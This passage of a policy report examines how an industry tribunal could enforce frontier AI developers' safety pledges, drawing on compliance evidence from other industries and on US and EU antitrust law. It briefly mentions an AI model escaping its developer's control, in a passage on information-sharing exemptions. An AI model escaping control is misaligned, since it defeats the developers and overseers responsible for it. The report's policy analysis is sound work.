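Commercial terms add to the pressure. Some contracts bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters, which had seen one. In October the developers were also discussing whether to have their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and whether to bar those evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. The developers' concern about trade secrets is fair, but an evaluator who can work for only one company at a time has more to lose by annoying it.

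The field is also small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR shares a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, which probably means they have crossed paths professionally with the developers.

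Terms have improved, at least for the best-known evaluators. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, partly because it had done all of it under a non-disclosure agreement. By 2026 the four companies in its risk report had no right to approve the final text. Anthropic gives newer evaluators less freedom. Those in the lowest of its three tiers, which currently includes SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

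A tribunal could get evidence from evaluators without asking them to make accusations. If members agreed that every outside evaluation would go to the tribunal automatically, with the evaluator's account of how much time and access it got, the tribunal would learn about SecureBio's four days without SecureBio having to complain about a client. The developer would still decide which evaluators to invite.

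### California's proposals on auditors

California has come closest to taking the decision on independent testing away from developers. An early version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two narrower laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Independent testing was still voluntary when he signed them.

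Later that month, after the Hugging Face attack, Newsom asked a group of four experts for stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reported that one proposal was to make developers host a designated verification organisation on site. On 18 November, the experts published recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

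Two of their proposals address evaluators' dependence on developers. California would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, so that developers no longer hired their own. The panel separately recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

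Having the state assign auditors would do more than licensing them, because a licensed auditor may still depend on the developer for its next contract and so have a reason not to report that the company kept it waiting for transcripts. The state would still be choosing from the same few dozen organisations, and the developer would still control the servers, so the state would also need to set minimum terms for time and access. Assigned auditors would answer to the state, which would make them useful witnesses for a public regulator but perhaps awkward ones for an industry body.

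None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Its report doesn't mention any commitment from him on who should assign the auditors.

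## Whether tribunal rulings change what companies do

Suppose an employee comes forward, the records support her, and a tribunal rules that a developer skipped the outside tests it had promised. The developer might run the missing tests within a month but skip them again for its next model, while its rivals go on skipping theirs. When people say that a tribunal works, they may mean that companies obey its rulings, that companies that lose a case don't break the rules again, or that the whole industry breaks the rules less often. Tribunals mostly publish figures on the first, which is the easiest to count.

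### What a compliance rate counts

Advertisers comply with around 95% of decisions by NAD, its appeal board and a sister body for direct selling, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *How National Advertising Division has increased trust in dietary supplement advertising*. The British system's own figure is similar, at 97% for formal investigations in the first half of 2025.

Both numbers depend on which cases they include. NAD closed 143 cases in 2025 and referred 12 to the government, so about 92% ended without a referral. But many of those cases closed without a ruling. NAD found a problem in 86, and if all 12 referrals came from that group, about one in seven of those advertisers refused to comply. The true share is probably lower, because NAD also refers advertisers who decline to take part. The British rate leaves out the great majority of cases, which the Advertising Standards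 Authority settles informally or closes without investigating.

Voluntary participation also raises compliance rates. Advertisers who would rather fight in court can avoid NAD, so those who take part have largely decided to accept the result. The press is a cruder example, since a compliance rate for the Independent Press Standards Organisation would not cover the *Guardian* or the *Financial Times*, which never joined.

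Companies also give up little by obeying advertising rulings. They change a slogan, and the campaign may be over anyway by the time a 14-week review ends. We therefore can't infer from the 95% compliance rate whether companies would obey a ruling that required them to hold back a product.

A high rate of compliance with rulings can mean little, as British drug promotion shows. Zetterqvist and colleagues collected every ruling by the British and Swedish industry bodies from 2004 to 2012. In Britain, 597 cases ended in a breach, and in 33 of them (about 5.5%) the company had broken an undertaking it gave after an earlier ruling. British drug companies therefore seem to have kept their word about as often as American advertisers comply with NAD. Some broken undertakings probably went unnoticed, because the British body opened only two cases from its own monitoring in those nine years. The figure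 also doesn't reflect how often the same companies came back for other breaches.

### Repeat offenders among drug companies and brokers

Forty-six companies committed at least one serious breach in Britain or Sweden over the period, and seven committed more than ten each. Pfizer had 19 and Bayer 16. Novo Nordisk had 12, a decade before the British industry association suspended it. A company can withdraw every advertisement a tribunal objects to and still commit a breach with the next one. In Sweden, Bayer even kept making the same claim, that its impotence drug Levitra worked rapidly, despite three successive rulings on the point.

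The counts may partly reflect company size, since all seven companies were among the 17 largest in the world by drug sales, and larger companies run more campaigns that could break the rules. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show how these companies would have behaved without a tribunal.

The trend in breach rulings does not show whether they deter companies either. Breach rulings in Sweden fell by 23% between 2004 and 2012, but the amount of promotional material that companies sent in for checking fell by 41%, mostly because they bought far fewer advertisements in medical journals. Breaches may have fallen only because there was less promotion. Serious rulings then rose in 2013, from one to nine in Sweden and from eight to 15 in Britain.

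American brokers face much heavier penalties, and some also reoffend. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected the employment and disclosure records of about 1.2 million people registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. Many kinds of disclosure involve no wrongdoing, so they counted only six of the 23 categories as misconduct, including regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour.

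About 7% of the advisers had a misconduct record. The paper gives the share of repeat offenders among them as roughly a third in its abstract and a quarter in its introduction. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, and the gap remained in comparisons with colleagues at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time.

Employers did punish misconduct, and nearly half of the advisers who committed it were no longer at their firms the following year. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year. They tended to move to firms that already employed more advisers with misconduct records and were less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct.

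All these records were public, and the researchers conclude that clients could have avoided a substantial amount of misconduct by staying away from advisers with a history of it. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary investors, and in counties with older and less educated residents. Publicity seems to discipline advisers mainly when their customers know that the records exist and can understand them.

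This is weaker evidence against FINRA than it first appears. Some of the misconduct came from customer disputes on which FINRA's disciplinary panels never ruled. FINRA also bars many of the worst offenders from the industry, so the people who reoffend are those it allowed to stay. Good Authority's *This is how unethical financial advisers can get away with it* suggests that some of them may be dishonest by nature, while others may have lost their good name and see little reason to behave well afterwards. A tribunal should expel the first group, but it might do better to offer the second a way back, as the British drug industry did with Novo Nordisk.

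### Breaches that no tribunal sees

Whether an industry breaks the rules less often is the hardest thing to measure, because a tribunal counts only the breaches it finds. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*, a 2023 study of Canada, describes an industry code with no recorded violations, run by a body that relied entirely on complaints. Canadian drug companies may have followed the code perfectly, but a clean record can also mean that breaches went undetected, as it did for a while with phone hacking in the British press.

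Researchers can avoid this problem by checking the conduct themselves. The Canadian study cites one such check, of antidepressant advertising in Swedish medical journals, which a 2013 paper, *Misleading Advertising for Antidepressants in Sweden*, reported in full. The Swedish industry bodies had found 23 violations among 124 different advertisements. Independent reviewers found another 24, so the bodies had missed about half of the violations, even though they actively look for them and anybody can read the advertisements.

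To measure doping, Rolf Ulrich and colleagues surveyed 2,167 competitors in 2011 at the World Athletics Championships and at the Pan Arab Games in Doha. They used a randomised response method, in which chance decides whether a person answers the sensitive question or a harmless one. Nobody can tell which question any individual answered, but the researchers know the odds and can work out the overall rate.

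The review *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* (2026) reports estimates that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan Arab Games had doped in the previous year. Drug tests at the two events came back positive for 0.5% and 3.6%.

The test results and survey estimates measure different things. A test detects only what is, or recently was, in the body, while the survey asked about a whole year and every prohibited substance and method. The survey estimates are also open to dispute, and *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) re-examined them in light of later evidence. Randomised questions generally give more valid answers on sensitive subjects than direct ones, as *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* notes, but athletes who misread the instructions can still distort the result. Even if the World Championships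 estimate was four times too high, doping would still have been about 20 times as common as positive tests.

That is a discouraging result for a system with career-ending bans and a separate court, though the survey took place before the World Anti-Doping Agency began its current programme for checking national agencies. A later survey of American athletes allows a more hopeful reading. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* (2024) found that doping was no more common in sports that the national agency considers high-risk than in others. Athletes in the highest-risk group normally face the most tests and have to name an hour every day when a tester can find them. The researchers suggest that this extra attention may have brought doping down to the level of other sports. The agency's risk categories may also have been wrong, or athletes in the riskier sports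 may have been less candid.

### Responsible Care, a code without sanctions

The chemical industry provides a better test because some companies signed up to its code and others did not. The American trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which covered more than 100 management practices.

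Like the Seoul commitments, the codes told companies what to work on but let each company set its own targets. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be. Companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside had to verify. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could in theory expel a company, but had never done so.

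Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996, starting before the programme existed. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and type of production would predict.

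Companies with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, which fits the worry that a weak code attracts companies that need protection from criticism. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members continued at roughly the same pace.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their early emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The study measured routine emissions, so it could have missed a drop in accidents or better emergency planning. The programme may even have helped by drawing public attention to the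 companies that had stayed out.

In 2002 the industry said it had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the research he did with Lenox for directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Research that the industry did not commission may therefore have improved the programme when the association's own procedures had not. The research was possible only because the law already required chemical plants to publish their emissions.

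### What a fine would have to be

Economists studying deterrence usually start by calculating the expected cost of breaking a rule, which is the chance of a finding multiplied by the penalty. A company that cares only about money will break the rule whenever it expects to gain more than this cost.

The largest fine the Independent Press Standards Organisation can impose is £1 million, or about $1.3 million. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in that much in about 14 minutes. Suppose skipping the promised outside tests lets the developer release a model a week early and earn an extra $20 million in profit. If the chance of a finding is one in two, roughly what the Swedish industry achieved with antidepressant advertisements, the expected fine is $650,000. The fine would have to exceed $40 million for skipping the tests to lose money on average.

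But safety tests, unlike advertisements, are not public. If the chance of a finding were one in 20, the fine would have to exceed $400 million.

No voluntary tribunal comes close to that. Zetterqvist and colleagues calculated that charges on drug companies averaged about 0.005% of annual sales in Britain and 0.014% in Sweden. The developer in the example would pay between $2.5 million and $7 million a year at those rates. The researchers concede that the charges exist to cover the cost of running the system. They estimate that the US Justice Department recovered about 0.8% of American prescription drug sales in whistleblower cases between 2009 and 2012, a rate that would cost the developer $400 million a year. Some scholars doubt that even the American penalties deter drug companies.

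A fine of that size would be hard to collect from a company that is free to leave. Raising the chance of a finding may be easier, and in the formula it matters as much as the size of the penalty. If outside evaluators worked in the developer's offices and reported every missing test, a fine of a little over $20 million would be enough. That is still very large by the standards of industry tribunals, but it is one-twentieth of the fine needed when hardly anybody is checking.

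The example leaves out the effect of publicity, which the British drug tribunal has described as its main sanction. A ruling that a developer broke a safety pledge might lose it government contracts or staff, or prompt a regulator to step in. Any of these could hurt the company more than the fine. The formula also leaves out delay. A penalty that comes a year after the release, the average wait in British drug cases, will probably worry a company less than one that comes before it.

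### Conditions that go with real change

The clearest contrast with Responsible Care is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear plant operators set up to regulate themselves. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees's judgment that it greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute covered fewer companies than Responsible Care, they competed less fiercely, and a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed it. Twice the institute gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant, ordering a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that penalties may need to come from "informed outsiders", who have no stake in the result and know enough to judge it.

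In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with clean-air law. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Close inspection seems to have supported companies' own motives for complying, while a direct threat may have led companies to make promises only to placate the regulator.

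The same study found that plants with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Together with the finding that dirtier companies joined Responsible Care, this suggests that voluntary codes may attract the companies that most need to change and then have the least effect on them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

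There is good evidence that active monitoring finds breaches. Swedish drug companies have to send much of their promotional material to the industry's examiner, and his checks started 47% of all cases from 2004 to 2012, including many of the most serious. In Britain, monitoring started 0.2% of cases. It is less certain that monitoring also prevents breaches, since Swedish companies together still committed more than one a week.

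None of this research is an experiment, and nobody has compared similar companies with and without a tribunal. The chemical study comes closest, because it has a comparison group and an outcome that the industry did not measure itself. The broker and drug studies follow only people and companies already under a tribunal, and the case for the nuclear institute rests largely on one scholar's account of an unusual industry. So there is fairly good evidence that a code changes little when no outsider checks compliance and companies face no consequences for ignoring it. There is weaker evidence that a tribunal backed by inspectors and a regulator changes a great deal.

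## What antitrust law lets competitors do to one another

Heavier sanctions would probably make an AI tribunal more effective, but in the United States they would also make the tribunal easier to sue. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A tribunal run by competitors is an agreement among them to set rules and act together against anyone who breaks them. A company that the tribunal punished unlawfully could sue for three times its losses.

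The company could attack the sanctions as a group boycott, a joint refusal by competitors to deal with somebody. It could also attack the rules as an agreement to limit output, which includes a product's quality and how soon it is released as well as how much of it the members sell. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. They treat price fixing and other agreements that serve only to stifle competition as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without examining their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the competitive benefits. Defendants usually win under the rule of reason, so much of the dispute is over which test applies.

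### The Supreme Court's cases on industry bodies

In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, an association of dress designers and manufacturers, built a fairly complete tribunal to stop cheaper rivals from copying its members' designs. Members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, heard disputes over whether a dress was one, allowed appeals and fined members who supplied blacklisted shops. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) the Supreme Court upheld an order against the scheme and objected specifically to its "extra-judicial tribunals". The Court held that even if copying was wrong, the members could not punish it by boycott.

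*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) concerned Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member of the exchange but relied on direct telephone lines to firms that were. The exchange ordered its members to disconnect him and would not tell him why. It argued that the Securities Exchange Act protected it from antitrust claims because the act required it to police its members. The Court accepted that the act could excuse some joint refusals to deal, but only where they were necessary for self-regulation, and found that self-regulation did not require the exchange to cut Silver off without notice, reasons or a hearing.

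The most important case for AI is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that the rule protected the public because price competition would push engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The Court refused to consider the argument. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can show that its agreement helps competition, but it cannot argue that competition itself is harmful. Frontier developers who say that racing one another makes AI dangerous make much the same argument as the engineers.

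In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers had done in its name, although it had gained nothing and had never approved their actions. The society wrote the boiler safety code that most states had adopted as law. Hydrolevel made a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, and an executive of its main competitor was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a question to the society, and the chairman then drafted the society's reply, which implied that a device like Hydrolevel's was unsafe. The competitor's salespeople showed the reply to customers.

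The Court was more forgiving in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member without notice, reasons or a hearing. The expelled shop could still buy from the cooperative at the same price, but it lost its share of the annual profits. The Court held that the expulsion would be a boycott illegal per se only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete, and that the lack of a hearing did not change that.

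*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a National Fire Protection Association vote on whether to approve plastic conduit in its electrical code, which many local governments adopt. Conduit is the tubing that protects wires. Steel-conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel makers had followed the association's rules, and they claimed the immunity that courts give to people lobbying a government. The Court refused to treat a private association with competitors among its members as a legislature. It said that private standards can benefit competition when associations base them on objective expert judgment and use procedures that stop interested members from biasing the outcome.

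State governments can authorise conduct that antitrust law would otherwise prohibit, and in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) a licensing board claimed that protection. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats. After dentists complained about cheaper teeth whitening in salons and shopping centres, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering the sellers to stop, and they did. The Supreme Court held that a regulator controlled by people active in the market it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor has to review the substance of decisions and be able to veto or change them, and it can't be a participant in the market itself.

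SEC supervision can protect FINRA from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court found that the SEC's supervision of fixed brokerage commissions implied immunity. An AI body that the industry set up by itself would have no such supervisor and no such immunity, even if the White House encouraged it. In the 1930s, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to raise petrol prices, but the Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that the officials' tacit approval gave the companies no protection.

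### Working rules for a tribunal

None of these cases involved a body that judged companies' own promises, so applying them to AI takes some extrapolation. They suggest the following:

- Give the accused company notice, reasons and a hearing. After *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* a missing hearing does not make an expulsion illegal by itself, but it makes it hard to explain the decision as anything other than an attack on a rival.
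- Judge against written criteria that an outsider could apply. A safety framework with numerical thresholds would help, and "responsible development" would not.
- Keep people with a competing interest away from the decision. In *Hydrolevel* two volunteers were enough to make the whole society liable.
- Match the sanction to the breach, and avoid withholding anything that a company needs to compete.
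- Don't count on immunity unless a government body with no stake in the market reviews the substance of the rulings.

The tribunal would need to handle evidence with similar care. A case about skipped tests would involve unreleased models, their capabilities and their launch dates, which competitors are not supposed to tell one another. The tribunal's own staff would have to hold that material and keep it from the member companies, including any on the board. The National Advertising Division lets advertisers show it trade secrets in private, which is a usable precedent, although a model's launch date is harder to keep from a rival than data about a product like toothpaste.

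By these standards, the Appeal Board for British drug promotion does fairly well on procedure, but some of its members are executives of companies that may compete with the accused. An American version would be safer if it used only retired executives or no executives.

### The European Union's version

A tribunal for developers that sell worldwide would also have to satisfy European competition law, and the leading cases come from sport. David Meca-Medina and Igor Majcen, two long-distance swimmers, tested positive for the steroid nandrolone in 1999 and received bans that the Court of Arbitration for Sport later cut to two years. They complained that the doping rules restricted competition. In 2006 the EU's Court of Justice held that competition law applies to sporting rules but permits restrictions that are inherent in pursuing a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. The swimmers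 lost because they had not shown that the nandrolone limit or the penalties were excessive.

The *Meca-Medina* defence is more favourable to self-regulators than *Professional Engineers*, because a court can consider an aim such as honest sport, and perhaps safety, directly. But the Court of Justice narrowed the defence in *International Skating Union v. Commission* (2023). The union organised speed-skating events and also decided whether anybody else could. Skaters who entered an unauthorised event risked a ban, at one time for life. The Court found that the arrangement had an anticompetitive object, because nothing ensured that the union would use its power according to transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. A body in that position cannot rely on *Meca-Medina* and must instead prove, under a stricter exemption in the EU treaty, that its rules bring efficiencies that consumers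 share.

Frontier developers that decided when a rival could launch a model would look much like the skating union. If they only checked whether a company had run the tests it promised, they would have a stronger case for being treated like the anti-doping authorities.

### How the legal risk varies with the sanction

Suppose half a dozen frontier developers founded a body to judge their safety pledges, and two of them also sold computing power. Suppose the body then ruled that a member had released a model without the outside tests it had promised.

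Publishing that ruling would carry the least antitrust risk, because others could still deal with the company and it could ignore the ruling. Publication may even help competition, since customers can compare safety promises only if somebody checks whether companies keep them. The main danger is liability like that in *Hydrolevel*. If a rival's employee helped write the ruling and the rival's salespeople then took it to customers, the body could be liable even if it didn't know about the plan.

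If the body demands a fix, the antitrust risk depends on the fix. An order to run the missing tests holds the company to a promise it made independently. An order to withdraw the model until the tests are complete keeps a competitor's product off the market, and the other members gain from every week of delay. A rule that all members must test for the same minimum period would be riskier still, because the members would have agreed on how slowly to release their products. Courts can be strict about fairly modest rules of this kind. In 1982 a federal court held that American broadcasters had violated the Sherman Act by agreeing not to run commercials of under a minute that promoted more than one product, and the broadcasters abandoned their advertising code.

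Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers*, the legality of expelling the member depends on what membership provides. If it provides only a badge and a seat at meetings, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the body would probably win. If federal agencies bought only from developers that met the body's standards, as Thomas suggests, and meeting them in practice required membership, an expelled company would lose its federal customers. The more useful membership is, the more expulsion would deter violations, and the closer it would come to an illegal boycott.

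Cutting off the company's computing power would carry by far the greatest legal risk. A developer can't train or run a frontier model without it, and the members supplying it would be acting jointly against a competitor, as the dress manufacturers did against shops that stocked copies. A court could well find this illegal without considering the safety reasons for it. Google and Microsoft compete with other developers, whereas newspapers that refuse space after a British Ad Alert don't compete with the companies they turn away. A cloud provider that independently cut off a customer under its own terms of service would face much less legal risk, though it might struggle to show that the decision was its own if a tribunal had just recommended it.

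The body could instead refer the company to the FTC or a state attorney general. This would put serious pressure on the company with much less legal risk to the body, because courts generally protect genuine requests for government action from antitrust claims and the agency would make its own decision. As with the National Advertising Division's referrals, though, the agency could act only on a possible violation of law.

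### What American officials said in 2026

Companies have had less guidance than usual on what antitrust law allows. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on new guidelines, and the FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible topics. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, noted that the comment period had closed in May and that the agencies had issued no replacement. It also warned that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it.

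The International Center for Law & Economics argued that this uncertainty does harm mostly by keeping projects from starting. It cited an analysis suggesting that antitrust worries may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint 2025 safety evaluation to models they had already released. That is hard to verify because the companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models to themselves.

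In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed collaboration among AI companies "every single day" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). He was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration.

The subject became urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He proposed that companies agree on capability checkpoints, which would require a model with a given dangerous capability to have certain safety certifications before its development continued. He acknowledged that this was legally difficult and asked for a narrow government waiver for some safety conversations.

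FTC chair Andrew Ferguson responded within days that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that large developers wanted protection from competitors. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, as Baker Botts notes, so his scepticism has influence outside the FTC. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also opposed special treatment, as did Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden. Kanter argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so no exemption is needed.

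Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official now in charge of antitrust, was more welcoming. He said the administration was considering updating a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats. He added that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported.

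OpenAI took a different position from Anthropic. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and did not think they needed a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. He compared the talks to safety cooperation in the airline industry. Sam Altman also wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They are probably right about sharing incident reports or testing methods. But the talks seem to have concerned safety cooperation rather than an agreement to slow down, so OpenAI might still need a waiver for such an agreement.

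On 18 September, without waiting for the agencies, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They claim that the companies agreed to slow development, mostly on the day of Amodei's essay, when the other companies' leaders publicly supported him, and that subscribers will get less for their money. Public support is fairly thin evidence of an agreement, although the complaint also cites a July statement by senior staff at several labs about the pressure not to slow down alone.

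According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself or ask the government for rules, but they object to companies slowing down together. A tribunal that held each developer to its own pledge would fall somewhere between independent and joint action, since each company would choose its pledge alone but enforcement would be joint.

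On 3 December the Justice Department issued a nine-page memo on how prosecutors will assess a company's own controls in its use of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). The memo does not address antitrust. It draws on the White House Accord and "creates no new legal obligations".

### Pachocki's common limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went beyond judging pledges in a proposal published on 22 November. He wants developers to commit to common limits that none of them will cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*). Altman endorsed the idea. In September, Pachocki had called for voluntary slowdowns to become more common until the industry had shared safety requirements, backed by outside auditors, governments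 or international organisations, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a small unit of text. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'dan yapay zekanın gelişimine ortak sınır önerisi* explains that a lower score means better predictions. Pachocki has not said what the first limit would be or when it would apply.

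A tribunal could judge breaches of a common limit on perplexity more easily than breaches of most existing pledges. If everyone measured perplexity on the same text, the adjudicator would mostly be comparing two numbers. But the limit would be harder to defend under antitrust law, because it is an agreement among competitors about how good their products may become, and its purpose is to stop them from competing past that point. By contrast, a ruling against a developer that broke its promise of outside testing enforces a commitment the company chose for itself and leaves its rivals free to promise more or less.

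Developers could argue that the limit is temporary, that they would still compete on price and features, and that everybody would be safer. *Professional Engineers* seems to rule out the safety argument. One contributor to an expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reads the case that way, and adds that weighing competition against safety is beyond the agencies' expertise. Another contributor thinks the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but warns that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Boilers and electrical conduit are examples. A court that saw the limit as a plain restriction on output would not apply the rule of reason.

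### Routes to protection

Congress could pass a statutory exemption, which would give the strongest protection because it would bind courts as well as agencies. Thomas would include one for safety coordination in the law creating his FINRA-style body. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed something much narrower, which would let companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September Bloomberg's source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described, it would let a developer warn its rivals that a model had escaped, but it wouldn't let them punish the developer for letting it happen.

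A broader exemption looks unlikely now. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies have resisted one because it might entrench the largest developers. Most of the Chamber's panel also opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers partial protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and to bodies that write consensus standards, and those that notify the government in advance face ordinary rather than triple damages. The standards provisions also cover checking whether products conform to a standard, so a tribunal that applied a common testing standard might qualify, but one that judged each developer against that developer's own framework probably would not. The reduced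 damages for standards bodies cover only the organisation, so its member companies could still face triple damages.

Using the Defense Production Act, Thomas's suggested stopgap, wouldn't require new legislation either. The Act gives companies that follow a voluntary agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose, and government officials must attend the meetings. This could protect a body that Google, OpenAI and others joined, at least for actions the agreement spelled out. The agreement would need the support of a president who has been hostile to slowing AI down. It would also have to concern national defence, which fits a pledge to test for biological weapons better than one about misleading chatbots.

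A business review letter would probably be enough for a tribunal that only published rulings or asked for missing tests. A company or group describes its plan to the Justice Department, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

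A letter is much weaker than an exemption. It states only how one agency expects to use its discretion, so the department can change its mind, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. Mondaq notes, however, that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. The developers could apply for a letter now, attaching the proposed rules, the list of adjudicators and the sanctions. If the department objected to expulsion but not to publication, the developers would at least know which sanctions their tribunal could use before they set it up.

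## Applying advertising review to AI companies' claims

While developers work out what antitrust law would let a tribunal of their own do, two existing tribunals, NAD in the United States and the ASA in Britain, can already hear complaints about their advertising. NAD opened its first inquiries involving AI in 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2024* (2025). Google and Microsoft have since changed their marketing after NAD questioned it, and the ASA has ruled against several makers of AI apps. None of these cases concerned a safety pledge, but the two tribunals are the closest thing to a working forum for complaints against AI companies.

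### Which statements need evidence

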